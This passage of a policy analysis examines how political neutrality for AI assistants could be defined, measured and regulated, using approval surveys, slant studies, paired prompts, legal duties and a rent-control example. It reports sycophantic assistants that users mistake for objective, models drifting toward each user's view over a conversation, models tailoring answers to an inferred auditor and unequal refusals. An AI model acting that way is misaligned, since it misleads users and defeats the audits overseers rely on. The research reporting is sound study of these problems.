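| Claude Opus 4.6, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama Maverick, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
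| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |

On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. People preferred answers that argued their own case, but on average they rated the balanced answer only 0.06 lower. The drop was much larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent. The researchers attribute this to people objecting to any inclusion of the other side. One participant wrote of a balanced answer, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

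Grok's results show why the level of approval matters as well as the gap between the two sides. Its average gap was tiny, but it reached the frontier on only one issue because other answers usually pleased both sides more. The average also combined large gaps in opposite directions, since Grok favoured the liberal side on abortion and the conservative side on deportation.

The study is better suited to comparing styles of answer than to judging individual answers, because each answer had only about 19 raters. Each style had about 186 raters per issue. If their scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, the measured gap between the sides could still be off by about 0.09 in either direction. Some of the 12 wins may therefore be due to chance, although the averages across all 20 issues are much more reliable.

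### Perceived slant

For an earlier survey, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Respondents compared two answers at a time and said whether either was slanted, and in which direction. In all, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgments, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

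Respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans thought the models of all eight companies leaned left, and Democrats thought the same of seven companies' models. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that respondents thought OpenAI's o3 leaned towards the Democrats on 27 topics, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on six and leaned towards the Republicans on three.

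The researchers then told the models to be neutral. Respondents saw less slant in the new answers, Republicans especially, and said they trusted them more. When asked about the death penalty, for example, one of Google's models gave strong arguments on both sides and acknowledged that the country was divided.

The same team repeated the survey with models released by late summer 2025. Hall reports in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that respondents again saw a noticeable left-leaning slant in every major model except Gemini, and that Grok's was now the strongest. The 2026 approval study supports the general finding more independently, because a different team used a different measure and also found that most models pleased liberals more. Its result for Grok differs, but it tested a later version.

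The survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall compared Democrats with Republicans, while the one by Stray and colleagues sorted people by their position on each issue. Sorting by issue is more precise, since most participants in the approval study held a mix of liberal and conservative positions.

A *Washington Post* test in June 2026, described in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), also found a left-leaning slant, but it classified the arguments in the answers instead of surveying readers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test and got a similar figure under the same instructions, which limited answers to 30 words. Without the word limit,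 the figure fell to 62 per cent. It fell to 16 per cent when the author also removed the other instructions and left out questions about positions that few people in either party hold. Any survey standard would therefore have to specify the length of answers, because a short answer has little room for a second side.

### Whether approval rewards vagueness or flattery

Instructions to be neutral made models use more words such as "complex" and "careful". This supports the objection that people will approve of an answer because it says nothing they could dislike. Stray and his co-authors can reply that a specific answer should win more approval from both sides than a vague one, as in the rent-control example. Their participants complained about generic answers and oversimplification. But the study tested only one style of balanced answer, so it does not show how much detail an answer can include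 before one side objects.

Flattery is a more serious problem. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to flattering, neutral and challenging assistants, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. People may also not notice the flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants described a flattering assistant as objective or unbiased about as often as a non-flattering one.

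Hall reports the more encouraging finding that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant higher in quality. But people may be slower to notice a slant in an answer they like. The approval study is better evidence on this point because the researchers decided in advance which answers would take a side, and people liked the answers that took their own side.

Balanced approval can guard against flattery if both sides rate the same answer, because an answer that flatters one side will usually annoy the other. It fails if each user rates only the answer she receives. Based on the averages in the 2026 study, an assistant that gave conservatives the conservative case and liberals the liberal case would score 0.74 and 0.75. Those scores are as even as the balanced answer's, and both are higher. If each group rated the other's answer, the scores would be only 0.48 and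 0.47.

A regulator therefore could not rely on the thumbs-up buttons in a company's app. It would have to collect the answers that users with different politics receive, as Timoneda did with simulated users, and show each answer to both sides. The user's politics matter because models cover fewer viewpoints when they have information about the user's beliefs, as *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found.

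### Whether approval punishes true statements

An accurate answer can lose to a false one if one side dislikes it. Suppose the question is whether humans are causing climate change. A plain "yes" scores 0.85 with people who accept that they are and 0.30 with people who doubt it. A false answer saying that scientists are evenly divided scores 0.45 with the first group and 0.55 with the second. Neither answer scores higher with both groups, so both stay on the frontier, and the false one is chosen because the gap between its two scores is smaller.

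Stray and colleagues avoid this case by testing only disputes about values. Their climate question is whether to tax companies' carbon emissions. They also expect approval to encourage accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, but they say this still needs testing. The expectation is reasonable for a carbon tax, where each side has an interest in catching the other's errors, but less reasonable when one side's position is itself an error.

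Research on other subjects gives some reason for doubt. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary assistant with one told to put accuracy before agreement. When a user pressed them on factual questions, the ordinary assistant was right 59.6 per cent of the time and the second 81.9 per cent. But people who used the assistants for everyday tasks found the second less satisfying and less trustworthy.

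Hall thinks an assistant should state the facts when the evidence is overwhelming, whatever people think of the answer. He cites a 2024 incident in which a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society, and Gemini left the question for each person to decide. A law based on approval would therefore need a separate rule for questions of fact.

### Which groups count

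The rent-control example has two sides, but a real city may have more. Suppose 45 per cent of residents support rent control, 35 per cent oppose it and 20 per cent mainly want the city to build more homes. If a survey had categories for only the first two groups, an answer could pass without mentioning new homes.

The 2026 paper suggests choosing the groups with a statistical method that sorts people by their opinions. If the survey allows k groups, the method guarantees representation to any sufficiently like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. With five groups, the residents who want more building would qualify, because they make up a fifth of the city. With four groups, they would need to make up a quarter of the city, so they might be left out. The method makes the choice of groups less arbitrary, but somebody still has to choose k. In Stray's view, a survey could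 handle perhaps three to five groups.

The formula also gives each group equal influence, whatever its size. If 90 per cent of a city favoured a policy, the other 10 per cent would have as much say over the answer. Stray and his co-authors argue that this protects minorities and helps keep everyone using the same source of information. They acknowledge the criticism that equal treatment can preserve inequalities of power, but reply that people often disagree about which side has more power.

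Another survey measure does not require equal approval. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025) asked about 1,200 Americans how well answers represented their perspective, then measured the share of viewpoints that each answer covered. This makes smaller groups more likely to be counted. But adding a viewpoint never lowers the score, so the measure favours long answers that try to include everyone, which few people would want to read.

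### Whether a regulator could use a survey

Hall told Harrison that surveys give policymakers a way to start evaluating bias, while Grimmer told Fox Business that it was far too early to formulate regulation. A large company or a government could afford such a survey. Participants in the 2026 study received between $2.25 and $3.00 each, or roughly $17,000 to $22,000 in total, excluding fees and staff time. But a regulator would have to repeat the survey for new models, and could not yet save money by asking an AI to predict the results, because Hall's team found that models' judgments of slant often differed from people's.

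Setting a pass mark is harder. Suppose a law required approval of at least 0.60 from each side and a gap of no more than 0.05. On the averages in the 2026 study, Grok would pass with 0.60 and 0.61, and Claude would fail with 0.64 and 0.70, even though both sides preferred Claude's answers. Claude could comply by lowering its approval among liberals, without improving its answers for conservatives.

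A regulator could avoid this by using the paper's definition, which compares each answer with rival answers. But then a company whose assistant had not changed could break the law because a competitor had found a better answer.

Either version of the survey standard would give a developer little notice of what it must do, because the standard forbids answers that produce a certain reaction, and the developer can learn that reaction only by running the survey. By contrast, a rule against refusing to write one side's op-eds describes the forbidden conduct, so a company can check its own product against it.

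Public opinion can also change while the answer stays the same. Suppose the answer that gave both rent-control cases equal space scored 0.68 and 0.66 in January. In March a party leader begins calling all rent control theft, and by June opponents give the same answer 0.52. The company would then have broken the law even though it had changed nothing. The LessWrong post gives a real example, arguing that a model that supports birthright citizenship now looks more left-wing because many Republicans have changed their view.

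A legislature could reduce these problems by publishing the issues, the groups, the length of the answers, the pass mark and the exact wording of the survey in advance. Developers could then run the survey themselves before releasing a model. The wording matters because people agree more readily with some statements about an answer than with others. Participants' approval fell when an answer moved from their own side's case to a balanced one, but their agreement that the answer was "fair" fell by no more than 2 per cent. A company that failed the official survey should also get time to correct its answers before it faced a penalty, as contractors would under GSA's June draft.

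In the United States, penalties based on a survey would probably still violate the First Amendment. In 1992 the Supreme Court struck down a county's parade fees, which officials could raise if they expected a hostile crowd. It held that listeners' reaction to speech is not a content-neutral basis for regulating it. A survey standard would make the company's liability depend on how people react to its assistant's answers.

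A government agency choosing an assistant for its own website would have more freedom, because comparing rivals is a normal way to choose a supplier, even though it is an unfair basis for punishing a company. The agency could show several companies' answers to people on both sides and reject any product if both groups preferred the same rival's answers.

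## Where the duties conflict, and which are coherent for a system that writes its own answers

A housing department that chose its assistant by surveying both sides might buy a different product from one that used paired prompts, because the two tests measure different kinds of neutrality. The laws and proposals disagree even more. (The table omits China's standard, which demands conformity with official values.)

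| Duty or test | What counts as neutral | Who owes it | Evidence of a breach | Main failure for an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fairness doctrine, abandoned in 1987 | Reasonable balance on each public issue across a station's output | Licensed broadcasters | Neglect of one side of a specific issue | Answers to different users do not balance for any one of them |
| British due impartiality | Significant views get the weight the subject calls for | Licensed broadcasters | A significant view missing from a programme and those linked to it | Rules depend on programme type, and one conversation can mix several |
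| Texas House Bill 20 | Nobody loses visibility or access because of an opinion | The largest social media platforms | Removing or demoting a post for its viewpoint | An argument the model never writes has no excluded speaker |
| German media treaty | News outlets face the same fair, published criteria | Large search engines and similar services | Systematic departures from the criteria, or unfair criteria | Covers links better than blended prose |
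| German equality of parties | Every party has an equal chance to be found | State bodies | A tool that makes small parties hard to find | Does not bind private companies |
| US purchasing order | Truthful answers, with no deliberate partisan judgments that users neither requested nor can easily discover | Companies that sell to federal agencies | A slanted instruction or rating guideline | Intent is hard to prove |
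| FTC proposal | No hidden objective that competes with accuracy | Companies that sell AI to the public | An instruction that contradicts what users were led to expect | Allows an open slant |
| Blackburn draft | No discrimination by viewpoint or affiliation | Providers of "high-risk" systems | A poor result in an outside audit | Does not define which differences count |
| Paired prompts | Opposed requests get equally good help | Nobody, unless a law adopts the test | One side repeatedly gets worse help | Can penalise accuracy when the evidence is unequal |
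| Balanced approval | Both sides approve about equally, and no rival answer pleases both more | Nobody, unless a law adopts the test | A survey of both sides | Can prefer a popular falsehood |

A company could meet several of these duties at once, because they govern different things. It could write equally good op-eds for both sides, apply its published criteria to every newspaper and tell users about any unexpected objective. Other duties conflict with each other. A rule that every user must get the same answer would prohibit voting advice matched to a user's views. A due-weight rule would give little space to the view that humans are not warming the climate, whereas a paired-prompt test could require an equally good case for it.

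### Four answers about rent control

In this example, which uses invented figures, a city council proposes a rent cap. Sixty per cent of residents support it and 40 per cent oppose it. Twenty per cent of housing economists expect it to leave tenants as a whole better off, while 80 per cent expect it to leave them worse off, mainly because landlords would take flats off the rental market. A resident asks an assistant whether the city should adopt the cap, and the assistant has 200 words for the arguments. The company has surveyed supporters and opponents about different versions of the answer.

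| Rule | Words for the cap | Words against | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 100 | 100 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Space in proportion to public opinion | 120 | 80 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Space in proportion to expert opinion | 40 | 160 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Balanced approval | 130 | 70 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

Balanced approval gives supporters the most space because, in this city, they are harder to please. That is an awkward reason, and a campaign could gain space by teaching its followers to disapprove of every answer.

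One answer can meet both the public opinion and balanced approval duties here if the law tolerates a gap of 0.05, but only by luck. Equal space is also often compatible with balanced approval, since answers with equal paragraphs won on 12 of the 20 issues that Stray and colleagues tested. Equal space matches public opinion only when the public is evenly divided, and expert opinion matches public opinion only when residents agree with the economists.

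Equal space conflicts with following the evidence only if the assistant has to show the strength of the evidence through word counts. It could give each side 100 words and state plainly that most economists expect the cap to hurt tenants as a whole. Supporters of the cap would probably like that answer less, which would widen the approval gap. Evidence and balanced approval are therefore the hardest pair to reconcile when one side rejects the evidence.

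Much of the conflict disappears if accuracy takes priority over equal treatment, as it could under the purchasing order. The assistant would then base its forecast about flats on the evidence, and would have to treat views equally only on whether a sitting tenant's security matters more than a newcomer's chance of finding a home.

Public opinion is the weakest basis for deciding how long an argument should be. The resident may want to know that 60 per cent of her neighbours support the cap, but one sentence can tell her that. Stray and colleagues mention in a footnote that some people might prefer approval in proportion to the size of each side. In this city that could mean approval of 0.75 from supporters and 0.50 from opponents, which is close to what a one-sided answer scored in their study.

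### Whether neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no assistant could be completely neutral. Their first philosophical reason is that a commitment to neutrality already favours values such as tolerance and civility. Choosing the midpoint between left and right isn't neutral either, because moderates also hold a political position. Staying silent helps whichever side is stronger. An assistant that refuses to discuss the rent cap, for example, helps leave the present rules in place. They add that nobody could confirm that an assistant was neutral, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and its maker's intentions can never be fully known.

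Their technical argument is that people with political views write the training text and rate the model's answers. A model also chooses its words partly by chance, so it could be neutral on average and still give a particular user a biased answer.

These arguments are a good reason not to pass a law that demands complete neutrality, but they are less damaging to a modest duty. A chair who gives each speaker at a public meeting three minutes is committed to civility, but has still treated both sides of the rent debate alike. Courts cannot fully know a landlord's intentions either, yet they decide housing discrimination cases from documents and patterns of behaviour. The point about chance is a reason to penalise only persistent patterns.

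*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* goes further, claiming that political bias cannot be well defined because neutrality is not. This is a fair warning about any score that measures a model's distance from a neutral point. But an inspector doesn't need to know where that point is to see that an assistant wrote one op-ed well and the opposing one badly.

Fisher and colleagues use the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer. If asked about the rent cap, the assistant could refuse, avoid the question by offering a related fact, present every reasonable view, or take a side and label the answer as slanted. Avoiding the question can still seem to take a side. The researchers give the example of a reply stating that schools currently receive 30 per cent of the budget, which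 some readers would take as an endorsement of that share.

Another three approximations concern how a system behaves across all its answers. The system could treat all users and comparable subjects alike, which the researchers call uniform neutrality, or reflect each user's own bias, which they call reflective neutrality. The developer could also publish the system's leanings. The eighth approximation depends on the market, where assistants with different slants might offset one another.

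Uniform neutrality, which gives supporters and opponents of the cap the same answer, is the opposite of reflective neutrality, which gives each group the answer it already favours. A law that only required companies to "approximate neutrality" would let them choose either, so a legislature has to specify which one it wants.

### Separating a lean from bad reasoning

David Rozado, a researcher who has published widely on political bias in AI, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his work on forecasting, think that most tests confuse two things. They separate them in Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, a proposal on a site where researchers raise money. Viewpoint preference (VP) is a model's tendency to describe some people, institutions or opinions more favourably than others. Epistemic integrity (EI) is how well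 it handles evidence, which includes recalling facts, weighing evidence impartially, representing other people's arguments accurately and making forecasts with the right degree of confidence. They combine the two in a formula:

ideological bias = VP × (1 − EI)

A model with a viewpoint preference of 0.6 would have a bias of 0.42 if its epistemic integrity were 0.3, but only 0.06 if its integrity were 0.9. Under the formula, the same preference counts as bias only to the extent that the model handles evidence badly.

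This works well for climate science, where an accurate model should agree more often with whichever party is more accurate. It works badly for abortion, where a model could know every relevant fact, describe both sides fairly and still recommend the same law to everyone. Its bias would count as zero because its epistemic integrity was perfect, even though the evidence had never settled which law to recommend.

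The most useful part of the framework for a regulator is the "turnabout test", which changes the political cue and keeps the evidence the same. An update on Manifund reports results for thirty models. In one set of experiments, the models judged material such as mathematical proofs, computer code and CVs, and the researchers varied the politics of the person behind it. On average the models slightly favoured people on the left, and the more capable models did so less. In the other set, the evidence itself had a political setting, such as a study whose result helped one side. The leftward asymmetry was larger in these experiments, and greater capability did not reduce it. Telling models to ignore political cues or reason more carefully helped only partly.

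An auditor could apply this to rent control by showing a model two versions of a study with identical methods, one finding that a cap reduced evictions and the other that it increased them. An impartial reader would usually rate the methods equally. The auditor should not ask how likely each result is to be true, though, because someone who knows twenty earlier studies has good reason to doubt a finding that contradicts them all. Rozado and Tetlock have not yet compared the models with people, so their project doesn't show whether an assistant is worse at judging such evidence than the official it might replace.

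### What counts as a viewpoint

Unlike a platform's moderators, who receive finished posts, an assistant has to decide what the opinions on a question are before it can treat them fairly. Fisher and colleagues want it to present all "reasonable" views, a term they take from the philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left it vague.

One way to make the term usable is to ask experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI interviews experts of differing outlooks, turns their reasoning into written standards and builds AI judges to apply them. When the experts used the standards to assess the neutrality of AI news answers, their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The standards therefore seem clear enough for trained people to apply fairly consistently. But if experts still disagree after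 a larger group has considered the case, Forum AI takes a majority vote, which gives an inspector a rule to enforce even though the losing view may still be reasonable.

The exact definition of neutrality may matter less in clear cases. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had AI judges assess encyclopedia articles using a definition based on Wikipedia's policy, then repeated part of the test without it. About 86 per cent of the ratings did not change, and fewer than 5 per cent switched between positive and negative. The models may share a common-sense idea of neutrality, or they may have learned Wikipedia's idea from their training text and applied it in both tests.

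### Which issues are contested

Fisher and colleagues also asked assistants questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the researchers thought deserved direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model several generations old, presented several viewpoints 68.8 per cent of the time and avoided the question another 16.7 per cent.

Whether that was a mistake depends on the article. The declaration prohibits slavery, and giving equal weight to the case for slavery would be false balance. The declaration also gives everyone a right to a standard of living that includes adequate housing, but many people who accept that right disagree about whether it requires rent control. A legislature therefore could not settle the matter by listing documents that assistants must treat as beyond dispute.

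The choice of questions can create or remove a finding of bias. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated the *Washington Post*'s test on Claude without the word limit and other instructions, and found that 9.3 per cent of its answers were one-sided. Excluding "fringe" questions reduced the figure to zero. If a law counted those questions as contested, Claude would have to present a second side that few people in either party accept.

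### Words that have no neutral synonym

An assistant that discusses people who live in a country without permission needs a term for them. "Illegal immigrants" and "undocumented immigrants" each please one side, and repeating a long description in every sentence would be tiresome. A style guide can at least make the choice consistent and public.

An answer can also favor one side through its emphasis. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, tested for this by giving models the same request about paired subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, and scoring whether the rhetoric was even and how helpful the answers were.

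A model that hedges everything has even rhetoric but helps nobody, while one that enthusiastically adopts whatever position the user requests is helpful but may manipulate readers on both sides. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0 per cent for even rhetoric and 76.3 per cent for helpfulness. The researchers then trained a small open model on roughly 500 prompts for each aim, which raised its score for even rhetoric from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent and for helpfulness from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent. They used different AI judges for training and testing, so the gains did not come simply from fitting the model to one judge.

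The "Helpfulness Consistency" score has a serious weakness for legal use. Despite its name, it is an average across all answers, so a model that half-helped both sides would score the same as one that fully helped the left and refused the right.

The pairs also depend on political judgments. The test matches "Gun Control" with "Second Amendment Rights", a phrase that already implies a constitutional right is at stake. It also matches Islam with Christianity, treating one as a left-wing subject and the other as right-wing, which many believers in both religions would object to.

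### Long conversations

Suppose a resident asks ten follow-up questions, all about evictions. The assistant may write 900 words about tenants and 100 about landlords without favouring either side, because she chose the subject. Counting words over the whole conversation would therefore be unfair to the company. A better check is whether someone who asked ten questions about landlords' costs would get equally full answers.

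This is difficult to test because the two conversations diverge after the first reply and may no longer be comparable by the fifth message. An auditor can keep them aligned with a fixed script, as Timoneda did, but then some messages won't fit what the assistant has just written.

Chance and wording add to the difficulty. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave a political questionnaire to eight open models in 14 languages and found that the wording, the language and the format of the answers could all change a model's apparent position. It concluded that a single run was unreliable. These factors have more opportunities to affect the result in a conversation.

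Users can also push an assistant away from neutrality. Vetto, a company with its own test of election neutrality, notes that people with strong opinions find a neutral reply less satisfying than agreement. Training a model on users' preferences can therefore push it towards agreeing with them. An assistant that gives a fair first answer but agrees with each user by the sixth would pass any test that stops after one reply.

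### Service or flattery

*ConsistencyAI* (2025) interprets the federal neutrality principle as a rule against tailoring answers to an ideological worldview. This rule is sensible for facts but too strict for everything else. If a tenant and a landlord ask about a rent cap, the tenant may want to know whether her lease qualifies, and the landlord whether he can raise the rent after repairs. They need different answers, but both should get the same forecast about the supply of flats, with the same confidence.

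A law could allow an assistant to adapt its vocabulary, examples and choice of practical details to a user's circumstances, but forbid it from adapting its factual claims to her politics. Voting advice would need an exception, because the answer depends on the user's opinions.

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model tailored advice and find that political distortion is milder when people's preferences and existing beliefs point the same way, and matters most when they diverge. This contradicts the usual worry about echo chambers. A tenants' campaigner who is already sure that rent caps work may lose little from an answer that agrees with her, but one who suspects that caps reduce the supply of flats has more to lose, because honest evidence might change her mind. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that audits should include users whose preferences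 and beliefs diverge.

Tailoring can also distort measurements of bias. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that standard tests partly measure how models adapt to whoever seems to be asking. A model that assumed its questioner was a left-leaning researcher might give more left-wing answers than it would give a conservative user. If a law penalized the average lean on such a test, a company might train the model to score as neutral without stopping it from tailoring its answers to each user's politics.

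### Letting users choose the perspective

A company could let each user select a perspective, such as "argue as a tenants' advocate" or "give me the strongest case on each side". This would give users control that they lack under uniform neutrality. It would also be consistent with the federal purchasing order and the FTC proposal, since both allow a slant that the user has asked for. A developer could do it cheaply with a different system prompt for each option.

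The company would still have to choose the options on the menu. If it offered only "left", "right" and "balanced", the resident who wants the city to build more homes would find none that matched their view. Many people would never open the menu, so most of the dispute would be over the default setting.

A user who chooses a slant can still be influenced by it. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced the political decisions of people who knew about the bias. A company could reduce the risk by keeping the facts the same in every perspective. The tenants' advocate could then argue that security matters more than supply, but could not deny that landlords were likely to withdraw flats.

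### Competition among openly slanted assistants

Newspapers with different politics have long coexisted, and Fisher and colleagues suggest that assistants could do the same. Developers could certainly produce assistants with different politics. In a paper for the Manhattan Institute, Rozado points to studies in which fairly cheap additional training moved a model left, right or to the centre. A government that encouraged competition would not have to tell any company what to write, and *Moody* left that option open.

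Diversity among products does not guarantee diversity in what people read. Suppose there are ten assistants, five leaning each way, but one of the left-leaning ones has 70 per cent of the users. Most people would get one side even though the market offers a balanced choice. If users instead divided evenly by party, the totals would balance, but each person would still hear mainly from her own side. Rozado worries both that opinions could become more uniform and that society could split into hostile groups.

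Fisher and colleagues add that competition works only if people know how each assistant leans. They propose a "political nutrition label" that would report a system's leanings on several dimensions and in different countries, along with likely sources of bias such as the training data. The label would be more informative than a single left-right score, but somebody would have to choose the dimensions and run the tests.

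Demand for slanted assistants may be weaker than it appears. According to a Hoover Institution summary of the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, people were more interested in using a model again after it had been told to be neutral. But in another experiment, just over half the participants chose to continue with a flattering assistant. People may want neutrality when they compare political answers but agreement in conversation.

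Stray and colleagues argue that the purpose of neutrality is to preserve a source of information that opposing sides both trust. They think society needs several widely used neutral assistants, but they do not want every assistant to be neutral, since advocacy has its uses. A government could pursue that aim by accepting the duty for its own assistants and leaving private companies free to take sides.

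### Duties limited to refusals or elections

A narrower law could forbid only unequal refusals, as in the no-refusal version of Texas's ban. A company could still comply while writing one side's op-ed carelessly or refusing both sides. The duty would have those gaps but would still be coherent, because an inspector would never have to decide how much space landlords deserve in an answer.

A duty limited to elections would not require anyone to decide which viewpoints exist, because election officials publish a list of parties or candidates. The duty can also end when voting does. But it would not cover a slanted answer about rent control in a year without an election.

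Neutrality may also be the wrong priority during an election. *Polistemics* (2026), which tested models on political information in two countries, found only limited differences in how the models treated parties. The larger problems were that models misrepresented the material they were given and answered confidently when it was vague or contradictory. An election law based on these results would put accuracy and honesty about uncertainty ahead of balance.

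Sources can tilt voting advice as well. Miyazaki and Hall found that five models from three companies all recommended Japan's Communist Party to left-leaning voters, despite there being other left-leaning parties. They trace this to the party's unusually open website and to major news outlets that block AI companies from their sites. A rule about the wording of answers would not have corrected this. The companies could have given the models every party's platform, but a duty on the companies would not have made the outlets grant them access.

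### Who should hold the power to define neutrality

Defenders and sceptics of the federal purchasing order start from much the same premise. A City Journal article defending the order argues that every AI company builds values into its product, so the only question is which values. On this view, companies may choose any ideology, and the government may decline to buy their products. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, replies that the order would in practice make companies conform to the administration's ideology.

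The defenders are right that leaving companies alone is not neutral. A few firms decide how hundreds of millions of people hear about disputes such as rent control, and users can rarely see those decisions. The sceptics can answer that a customer who dislikes one company's assistant can switch to another, while an official definition could change all of them at once. That objection is stronger against regulation than against purchasing, but it applies to both if companies retrain the model they sell to everyone.

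Independent testers might reduce the disagreement. Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* argues that evaluators should be independent of both the companies and a government with an interest in the result. But Forum AI keeps its test questions secret, so the public has to trust its panel. Ike Brannon, in RealClearMarkets' *Let's Prevent 'Woke AI' Through Evidence, Not Edict* (2025), prefers open tests that agencies share and companies compete to pass. Open tests are easier to check, but companies can also train their models for them more easily, as with audits.

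The sceptics' objection matters less when an official has little to judge. Counting refusals, comparing the service that different users receive, checking links against published criteria and comparing a secret instruction with a company's specific promise all leave the official fairly little room to favour an ideology. The company can also know what each check requires before it releases its assistant. A duty to balance every answer lacks both advantages, because the company and the official must first agree on which views exist, which facts are settled and how much weight each argument deserves. They could apply the same wording to the rent-control question in good faith and reach any of the four answers in the example.
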